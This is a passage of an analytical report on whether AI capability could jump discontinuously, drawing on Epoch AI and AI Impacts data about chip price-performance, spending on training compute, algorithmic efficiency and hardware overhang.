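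The 2.6-fold figure for computing capacity covers the same year. Epoch AI measures that capacity in H100 equivalents, based on peak 8-bit operations. For example, one Google TPU v7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s because it is about 2.3 times as fast.

Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By mid-2026 they supplied 73 percent of the world's estimated capacity for agents but only 50 percent of its peak arithmetic. Per unit of peak arithmetic, Blackwell chips therefore support about 2.7 times as much agent work as other chips do on average. In the index, one GB300, a Blackwell chip, counts as eight H200s from the previous generation, although its lead in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

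Measured by agent capacity per dollar, Blackwell's arrival looks more like a jump. A GB300 costs more than an H200, but if it costs 1.6 times as much, it gives five times the agent capacity per dollar. That equals four years of progress at the 49 percent rate from the previous section. By Epoch's arithmetic-based figures, the improvement is 2.33-fold, or about two years of progress. Using the 49 percent rate for both is crude, because the price of agent capacity has its own trend, which may be faster.

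Some reported gains are much larger. At selected response speeds, SemiAnalysis measured up to 65 times the performance of an H100 system on a GB300 rack when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. A 65-fold gain per dollar would exceed the 54-fold gain that a ten-year discontinuity requires. But an older system can serve very few users near the fastest response speed it can sustain, so almost any newer system looks many times better there. AI Impacts excludes metrics that start from zero for much the same reason.

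The Inference Performance Index estimates what the hardware could do and does not account for the quality of the software or the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch tested it with the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 served about half as much as the index predicted. The comparison between generations still holds if older chips fall short by a similar proportion, but the software for Blackwell chips such as the GB300 may be less mature than theirs. The consultancy Artificial Analysis instead replays real coding tasks on a system and counts how many agents it can serve at acceptable speeds per megawatt of electricity. Megawatts may be the better denominator where a data centre is short of power.

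Epoch does not expect the 4.6-fold growth to last. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, so the total will grow more slowly unless sales speed up. The next generation of chips also brings a smaller improvement. Epoch estimates that a Vera Rubin GPU has about 2.2 times the agent capacity of a GB300.

### Kinks and released performance

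In the roofline formula, the scarcest input limits output, so output follows whichever input's trend is lowest at the time. If every input grows smoothly, output can't jump, but its growth rate can change abruptly when a different input becomes the scarcest.

Suppose a system has twice as much memory bandwidth as its processors need, and that arithmetic and bandwidth grow at Epoch's older rates of 35 and 18 percent a year. Output grows 35 percent a year for about five years, until the spare bandwidth is used up, and then grows 18 percent a year. The growth rate changes suddenly, but output does not jump. Because arithmetic has improved faster than data movement, such changes usually slow progress.

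Improving the scarce input can have the opposite effect, because it lets owners use performance they have already paid for. Suppose poor interconnects have reduced utilisation in a very large training run from 50 to 10 percent. If engineers made data movement five times more efficient, the same chips would deliver five times the useful compute. That gain equals four years of price-performance growth, although the chips' FLOP/s per dollar would not have changed. The idle capacity also limits the gain. If arithmetic became the bottleneck again after a fivefold improvement in data movement, a tenfold improvement would help no more.

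An H100 generating text for one user has nearly 300 times as much arithmetic capacity as it can use. Operators already use much of this spare capacity by serving several users at once, which leaves much less that could contribute to a sudden jump in AI capability.

Peak arithmetic per dollar is still a reasonable measure for training runs that stay below the data-movement limits. Memory and interconnects matter more for running agents, and progress in those has been less even. Running a model is also part of improving it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to the results. Developers have to generate a great deal of text before they can update the parameters, so chips that generate text more cheaply also make this kind of training cheaper.

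## Spending surges and jumps in training compute

Training compute has grown faster than price-performance, contrary to the second premise, which says that the compute an AI project can use follows price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. For *frontier models*, which it defines as those among the ten largest when they came out, growth was 5.3-fold a year over the whole period and about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. If price-performance grows 49 percent a year, it takes about 3.6 years to grow 4.2-fold.

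### More chips and longer runs

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into growth in the speed of each chip, the number of chips and the length of the training run. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each quantity over time for frontier models, and repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to measure the uncertainty. Each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

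| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Length of training run | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

These rates multiply to 3.6-fold, a little less than the directly measured 4.2-fold, because some models lack an estimate for at least one factor. Epoch left out utilisation because it could estimate it for only 22 models. Utilisation rose by about 10 percent a year and would account for roughly 7 percent of the growth.

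Faster chips also cost more, so the last row overstates what cheaper computing contributed. The compute identity separates spending from price-performance, so it gives a better split. The number of chips times their speed grew 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI uses price-performance growth of 35 percent a year in its work on training duration. At that rate, the value of the hardware in a frontier run must have grown about 1.8-fold a year. Spending on hardware then accounts for 44 percent of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33 percent and price-performance for 23 percent.

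If developers each year use hardware worth 1.8 times as much for 1.53 times as long, the cost of a training run rises about 2.7-fold a year. This is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which separately estimates that the cost for the largest models has risen 2.4-fold a year.

### The surge in chip sales

The total performance of chips sold also grew mainly because buyers spent more. In Epoch AI's price-performance data, quarterly spending on the tracked chips rose about 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold, so the total performance sold per quarter rose about 40-fold. On a log scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth (ln 16 ÷ ln 40).

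Spending mattered most at the beginning:

| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Total performance sold | Spending's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 to 2023 Q4 | 4.1-fold | 0.98-fold | 4.0-fold | All of it |
| 2023 Q4 to 2024 Q4 | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold | 71% |
| 2024 Q4 to 2025 Q4 | 1.6-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold | 43% |

In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, spending quadrupled in nine months while price-performance fell slightly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes that year's rise in Nvidia's AI sales as discontinuous and says growth then settled at about 70 percent a year. If growth had also been about 70 percent a year before the surge, a fourfold rise in one year would be a discontinuity of about 1.6 years.

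The surge did not lead to an equally sudden rise in the size of the largest training runs. Google's Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, held the record for training compute in Epoch AI's list of notable models for 14 months. Most of the new chips went to buyers other than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which Epoch AI estimates together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute supply roughly quadrupled each year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

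### AlphaGo Zero and Colossus

Training compute can rise much faster than price-performance and still rise smoothly. Epoch AI checked this by extrapolating fourfold annual growth from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. This predicts that the largest model would use 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Gemini Ultra came out. Epoch estimates that the two models used 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

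Individual models can still jump above such a trend. As with chips, the discontinuity is the number of years of normal growth that the gain equals, minus the years since the previous record.

The most promising candidates for a discontinuity in training compute are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Epoch excluded both when it fitted the frontier trend, because most of their training compute went into simulated games and they distorted the result. Including them would lower its estimate of growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. A search for discontinuities has to include such unusual points, even though it makes sense to leave them out when fitting a trend.

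By older estimates, AlphaGo Master used about 22 times the training compute of any earlier model, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as AlphaGo Master nine months later. Frontier compute was growing about 6.9-fold a year in the 2010s, so AlphaGo Master was roughly 1.3 years ahead of the trend. AlphaGo Zero kept the record for almost four years, partly because growth elsewhere slowed.

However, Epoch AI's later list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, several hundred times less. That is a tenth of the compute used for GNMT, a 2016 Google translation system, so there would have been no jump. The list includes no explanation for the change. Epoch may have stopped counting the simulated games, but this is a guess. Because the jump depends so heavily on what one counts, it is weak evidence that spending causes discontinuities.

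Colossus, the data centre xAI built in Memphis to train Grok 3, is a better-documented case. xAI installed over 100,000 H100s there. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the job took 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and was trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, seven times as much as Gemini Ultra. At 4.2-fold growth a year, a sevenfold increase takes 1.4 years. Grok 3 came 1.2 years after Gemini Ultra, so the discontinuity was about two months.

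| Model | Gain over previous record | Time since previous record | Growth rate used | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master (older estimates) | 22-fold | 3 months | 6.9-fold | 1.3 years |
| GPT-4 | 7.8-fold | 9 months | 4.2-fold | 0.7 years |
| Grok 3 | 7-fold | 14 months | 4.2-fold | 0.2 years |

Some of these jumps are smaller than the margin of error in the compute estimates. Epoch AI considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of three, or about nine months of growth, so GPT-4 and Grok 3 may not have been ahead of the trend. Release dates also only roughly indicate when developers trained the models.

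Colossus, the cluster that trained Grok 3, looks more unusual than the model. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* reports that Meta used 16,384 H100s to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Colossus had more than six times as many. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, from the newsletter Superintelligence, cites Epoch research estimating that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grows 2.5-fold a year, so a sixfold gain would be about two years of progress. But Meta's cluster was probably not the largest of its time, and Google had used more chips than Meta, of its own design, to train Gemini Ultra.

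Colossus did more to help xAI catch up than to push the field ahead. Grok 3 used about 12 times as much training compute as Grok 2, which xAI had released six months earlier. Measured against the industry's growth rate, xAI gained 1.2 years on its rivals. Ten days after Grok 3 came out, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which used about 60 percent as much compute as Grok 3. A single project's compute can therefore jump while the most compute used by any project stays near its trend.

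The size of a discontinuity also depends heavily on the choice of trend. If one expected training compute to grow at the same rate as price-performance, 49 percent a year, Grok 3's sevenfold gain would be 4.9 years of progress in 14 months, a discontinuity of almost four years. The second premise is false as stated, but an advocate of the argument could replace it with the claim that training compute follows its own steep trend. A ten-year discontinuity above that trend would require a run about 1.7 million times larger than the last record.

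### A tenfold larger run

Suppose a government or company trained a model with ten times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch's data at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The new run would need about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Immediately after Grok 4's release in July 2025, a run that size would have been 1.6 years ahead of the usual trend. By November 2026, the trend implied almost seven times Grok 4's compute, so the same run would be only about three months ahead. Undisclosed runs may have closed that gap.

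A three-month run of this size needs the equivalent of about 650,000 H100s, assuming 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit precision. At the prices in Epoch AI's data, GB200 chips with that much performance would cost around $10 billion, and the other hardware and the electricity might cost as much again. A large company or a rich government could raise this sum, and suppliers could produce the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

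The difficulty is having everything in place at once. Epoch AI estimates how long developers must wait at different levels of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the developer must do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | Half a year |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |

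Still larger projects would need more chip factories. The trend also keeps rising while a developer prepares. At 4.2-fold annual growth, the largest training run grows about 18-fold in two years, so a developer that needed two years to prepare a tenfold increase would end up behind the trend. To get ahead, it has to build unusually fast, as xAI did, or use chips that already have power and buildings.

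OpenAI could have taken the second route at the end of 2025 by giving about two fifths of its compute to one run for three months. Judging by the capacity of OpenAI's data centres, the run would have drawn around 0.7 gigawatts, more than twice what Colossus needed at first. The chips would not all have had to be in one place. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that developers trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across several clusters. A sudden tenfold jump in training compute was therefore possible, but it would have left OpenAI with less compute for customers and research.

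A hundredfold increase would be much harder. It would need about 6.5 million H100 equivalents, or a third of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. It would also pass 10²⁸ FLOP, where data movement starts to reduce utilisation on H100-era hardware. Even so, it would equal only 3.2 years of growth in training compute.

Investors may not want to take such large steps. Epoch AI argues that they will prefer to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what it earns, and then decide about the next one, because the returns are uncertain. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. A government that feared losing a race might care less about returns, and Epoch acknowledges that an "AI Manhattan Project" could shorten the waiting times.

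### Unused cheap hardware

Some people expect a jump because humans have larger brains than their closest relatives and far more impressive abilities. If brain size explains the difference, somewhat more hardware might also make an AI system disproportionately better. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware helped this much, developers would already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they approached human-level AI, because they would be unlikely to ignore a cheap way to improve their systems until the very end. A jump would then require these gains from hardware to become available suddenly, and AI Impacts knew of no particular reason to expect that.

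Before 2018, developers left cheap hardware unused. AlexNet, one of the largest models of 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. Four years later, GNMT took 6.6 × 10²¹, about 14,000 times as much. Price-performance growth of 33 percent a year would explain a factor of about three, so the remaining factor of more than 4,000 came mostly from using more chips for longer. The cost was small for a large company. Rahman reports that Google used 800 GPUs for one model in 2016, which would have cost $8 million even at $10,000 each.

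Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers were running experiments that were small for the hardware available. Once they learned that deep learning improved with scale, they quickly ran larger experiments, until runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and growth slowed. AI Impacts' reply seems to assume that developers know which investments will be worthwhile, but most developers did not know this in 2012.

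The catch-up took years, however. If frontier compute grew 6.9-fold a year from 2010 to 2018, when the later rate of 4.2-fold would have been sustainable, it would have ended the period about 50 times higher than at the later rate. That difference equals 2.8 years of growth at the later rate. Many developers contributed to this increase through a long series of models, so the trend became steeper without a single large jump, except perhaps AlphaGo Master.

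The reply is more convincing now that developers know about scaling and spend heavily on it, but they also hold back when they expect poor returns. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models were each roughly 100 times larger than the one before. If that pattern had continued, GPT-5's *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believes OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

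OpenAI's decision supports AI Impacts' view that developers look for the best use of their hardware. But if a new method made very large pretraining runs worthwhile again, a developer could move its existing chips to them within months. AI Impacts allows for this exception, where an opportunity appears suddenly.

### How long spending can outrun price-performance

Longer training runs have supplied a third of the growth in training compute, and they will probably stop getting longer soon. A developer that wants a model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and algorithms. If hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run of length T that ends on a fixed date is proportional to

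T × e^(−gT)

This is greatest when T = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold. Then g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty about the growth rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

Epoch found that training time for leading language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, in a sample of 38 models. At that pace, runs would reach the best length around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stayed constant and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, because the earlier decomposition attributes a 1.53-fold yearly increase to longer training. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, which would make growth depend even more on spending.

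Spending is also approaching limits. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected global capital expenditure on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1 percent of world output. The large cloud companies leading this investment were spending most of their operating profits on it. In the United States, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

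Leading developers can grow their compute faster than the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In a case Epoch considers, they start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that their compute could grow no faster than the total.

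To keep compute growing fourfold a year while price-performance rises 49 percent a year, spending on new chips would then have to grow about 2.7-fold annually. If it started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to postpone the problem. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. OpenAI's president said that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calculates that if AI companies' revenue keeps tripling every year, it will exceed the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest models of 2030 would require. A takeoff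 could raise revenue even faster, which might loosen the limits on spending at the time when a jump would matter most.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter by the industry as a whole had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If spending grows 70 percent a year and price-performance grows 49 percent, added capacity should grow at about the 2.5-fold rate.

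Even if spending suddenly stopped growing, growth in total compute would slow only gradually. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If companies had then kept spending at the 2025 level and retired no chips, improving price-performance would still have doubled the stock in the next year, then increased it 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the following two years. Growth would eventually approach 1.5-fold a year, and a developer with a constant share of the world's chips would then gain compute only at the rate assumed in the second premise.

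## Hardware-limited and software-limited progress

Spending and chip prices determine how much physical compute a developer has, but capability also depends on how well software uses it. The third premise is that sudden software advances add little. This is most plausible if AI is *hardware-limited*, meaning that researchers could build human-level AI with ideas they have now, or would soon find, if computing power were cheap enough. If AI is instead *software-limited*, researchers first need insights that better hardware does not supply.

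The hardware-limited view long predates modern language models. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute versions of it to the AI researchers Hans Moravec and Ray Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge. In the version Shulman and Sandberg describe, computers with more processing power than the human brain become cheap within a few decades, and the software probably follows within another two decades, so human-level AI arrives before 2060.

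Chess gave this view some support. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 with algorithms that were simple by today's standards, and its strength came from computing power, including 480 special-purpose chess chips. But Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers at the time suspected software was the bottleneck. Muehlhauser (2012) argued for an intelligence explosion without assuming that hardware trends determine software progress.

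### Shulman and Sandberg's argument

Shulman and Sandberg asked what each view implies about the speed of the transition once human-level AI exists. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their reasoning:

1. The more hardware an AI system has, the more it can do, because its owner can run more copies, or faster or larger ones.
2. If hardware is the limit, developers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford it. The first system therefore uses nearly all the hardware that a large project can buy.
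3. Little spare hardware remains for more copies, so further growth has to wait for new machines.
4. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving past the point where it could run human-level AI, while researchers look for the missing ideas.
5. When they find them, they can run many copies at once, and the transition can be very fast.

An optimist about software should therefore expect an early transition that at first goes only as fast as hardware improves, while a pessimist should expect a late and sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a "late but smooth" transition.

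The pessimistic case depends on the claim that 10,000 researchers working for a year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten, because important ideas are rare and each experiment has to finish before the next can build on it. Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI.

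This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI researchers hardly used the extra hardware until training runs grew rapidly in the 2010s. Before then, nobody could tell how much of the shortfall came from missing ideas.

### Whether progress can be late and smooth

A late but smooth transition is possible if software improves in many small steps. Suppose human-level AI needs a certain amount of effective compute, and the leading project has a ten-thousandth of it. If the project's physical compute grows 1.5-fold a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 1.2-fold, it closes the gap in about 16 years. If efficiency grew threefold a year instead, it would take about six years.

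Slow software caused the ten-year delay, but no surplus of hardware built up in the meantime. The project needs all its machines on the day it succeeds, just as in the hardware-limited case. This is because hardware and software can substitute for each other in the example, so the project uses any additional hardware to make up for its mediocre algorithms. Shulman and Sandberg's fourth step requires an idea that no affordable amount of hardware can replace. (The machines that trained the system could still run many copies of it, whichever input had been the limit.)

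AI could also come late because chips stop getting much cheaper. A hardware-limited project would then have to wait a long time and would still have no surplus hardware when it succeeded. Sandberg considered continued hardware progress plausible and did not discuss this case.

Their conclusion is more convincing if the transition comes late because it depends on one or two essential insights. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a few insights or many small innovations drive progress, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2013) published their debate as a book. Researchers have since tried to measure how fast AI software improves and where the gains come from.

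### How fast software improves

The estimate that training efficiency doubles about every eight months comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, and fitted equations of this form:

prediction error = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−at) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−bt)

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and t is time in years. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The error falls with more parameters, more text, and the passage of time, which stands for better algorithms. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, algorithmic efficiency grows each year by a factor of e^(a/α + b/β), estimated at a little under three.

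The equation makes software progress a smooth exponential by assumption, so the result cannot show whether progress was smooth. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time or differed between designs, and those fitted the data almost as well.

Another method is to choose a level of capability and see how much less compute successive models need to reach it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this easier by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale, which let them compare models with no benchmarks in common. The method still relies on few data points, so its estimates can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, it would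 imply that efficiency grows more than 200 million-fold annually.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. The lower estimates include one by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, and the highest is Epoch AI's best guess. The table gives the ranges that Epoch AI lists.

| Estimate | What it covers | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Range |
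|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 to 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The first range is wider than the one Ho and colleagues published because Epoch AI recalculated it with newer data. Even these ranges may be too narrow. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill argues that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

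Running models has become more efficient too. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked what it cost to reach a given benchmark score with openly available models. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that software cut this cost by about a factor of three each year.

Software is a major source of progress under any of the central estimates. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and training compute grows 4.2-fold, software accounts for 43 percent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Hardware price-performance, which improves 49 percent a year, accounts for only 16 percent, and the rest comes from higher spending and longer training runs. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, software's share rises to 62 percent and hardware's falls to 11 percent. The third premise can therefore hold only if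 software's contribution grows smoothly.

Better training data may account for much of that contribution. Epoch AI doubts that algorithms alone could raise efficiency tenfold a year, because DeepSeek-V3 would then be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, a model from six years earlier with a fairly similar design. It thinks most of the gain comes from data, which developers now filter heavily and often generate with other models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Developers can improve data a little at a time, which would favour smooth progress, but a method such as imitation can also bring a large gain at once.

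### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the measured rates. They started with a small *transformer*, the design that most language models have used since soon after its invention in 2017. They changed one component at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the components made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an *LSTM*, the leading earlier design, which is less than the 21.7 times obtained by multiplying their separate gains.

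Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at this small scale, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. To see why, suppose an LSTM's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−p), where C is training compute, and a transformer's falls faster, in proportion to C^(−q). The compute that an LSTM needs, divided by what a transformer needs for the same result, is then

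efficiency gain = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

where C is the LSTM's compute. If p were three quarters of q, the gain would grow with the fourth root of compute, and a 10,000-fold larger run would make the gain ten times bigger. Extrapolating their results to a typical notable model of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers divide the gains as follows:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total, on a log scale |
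|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' figure is 6.5 times as large, and the gap might reflect better data or many small changes that nobody tested. On these numbers, two advances matter far more than all the rest, and Gundlach and colleagues call software progress "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest".

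Epoch AI points out that the result extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which all used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the extrapolated result.

If the result is roughly right, it blurs the distinction between hardware-limited and software-limited progress. No amount of hardware would have produced the idea of the transformer, but most of its eventual value appeared only as developers scaled it up. Some of what researchers record as software progress then comes from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A series of increasingly large models of this kind gains 63 percent in efficiency each year when compared with an LSTM,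 but stays exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with a simple formula, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. A breakthrough that raises A to 1,000 doesn't change capability at first, because compute (T) is now the smaller number. When compute later grows to 100, capability reaches 10,000, compared with 1,000 under the old algorithms. The breakthrough makes growth steeper without causing a jump, which supports the argument that smooth hardware progress limits sudden jumps.

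Large advances may also be hard to find without large computers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* surveyed past advances and found that the biggest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a convincing experimental answer to the same question in chess.

However, software progress does not always need more compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Growing training runs cannot explain this gain, because the performance target is fixed. They also suggest that growing compute may have led developers to methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed supply, developers might have looked for methods that make better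 use of small training runs.

### The transformer and reasoning training

The transformer is the strongest candidate for a discontinuity in software. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2017 levels of compute, though they used a modern version of the transformer that includes some later improvements. Ho and colleagues estimate a 60-fold gain. Researchers were still publishing improved LSTMs in 2017, so little time passed between those improvements and the transformer.

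The size of the jump, measured in years, depends on how fast software was otherwise improving. The next table shows the results for four rates. The last column also includes 4.1-fold annual growth in training compute, Epoch AI's figure for notable models.

| Software growth taken as normal | Rate per year | Years of software progress | Years of software and compute progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' average for 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 3.9 to 4.2 | 1.7 to 1.8 |
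| The same, without the transformer's 60-fold gain | 1.8-fold | 6.9 to 7.4 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues' "other changes", plus the unexplained 6.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 16 to 17 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| "Other changes" alone | 1.1-fold | 47 to 50 | 2.7 to 2.9 |

The first rate is too high to be a fair baseline because it includes the jump itself. The last is probably too low because it leaves out gains from better data. AI Impacts' method requires the trend before 2017, which none of these rates measures directly. The transformer may well have been a moderate discontinuity in algorithmic efficiency, equal to more than ten years of ordinary software progress.

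The premise concerns capability, though, which depends on both software and compute. Compute was growing so quickly that the transformer put developers less than three years ahead of the combined trend at any of the four rates. As Shulman and Sandberg's argument predicts, a later discovery would have caused a somewhat bigger jump, because more hardware would have been available. Had researchers first tried a transformer in 2023, they could have made the full 352-fold gain almost at once, equal to 2.9 years of combined progress at the 1.8-fold rate.

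Reasoning training caused a smaller jump. It teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. That equals 2.1 years of software progress at threefold growth a year, or 0.9 years of combined progress if training compute also grows 4.2-fold a year. Part of the gain comes from the extra inference compute these models use, so it isn't purely a gain in efficiency.

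Capability scores show a similar pattern. On the combined scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the highest score rises by about 0.55 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model from June 2024, scores 1.81, and o1, whose full version came out that December, scores 2.28. At the usual rate, that gain would have taken ten months instead of six, so o1 represents a discontinuity of about four months. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, scores had risen by only 0.17 points a year. Against that slower trend, o1 was 2.3 years ahead, but the trend looks unusually slow because it starts with GPT-4, which was itself a large advance.

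A ten-year jump would require a far larger advance than either of these. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and training compute grows 4.2-fold, a single software advance would have to improve efficiency about 100 billion-fold. If training compute grew only as fast as price-performance, the advance would still have to improve efficiency about three million-fold, over 100 times the total software progress that Ho and colleagues measured for 2012 to 2023.

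## Hardware overhang

The fourth premise is that little usable hardware stands idle. People call a stock of machines that new AI software could put to work at once a *hardware overhang* or *compute overhang*. *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends defining the term at every use, because readers understand it in conflicting ways. People mostly use it for three situations:

- **Software lags behind hardware.** Chips keep getting cheaper while researchers lack an idea they need. This is Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited case.
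- **A training run ends.** Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the developer can run many copies on the machines that trained it.
- **AI development pauses.** A government bans large training runs for some years, chips improve in the meantime, and developers can train much larger models on the day the ban ends.

Training runs end all the time, so the overhang they leave is the easiest to estimate.

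### Copies on freed training hardware

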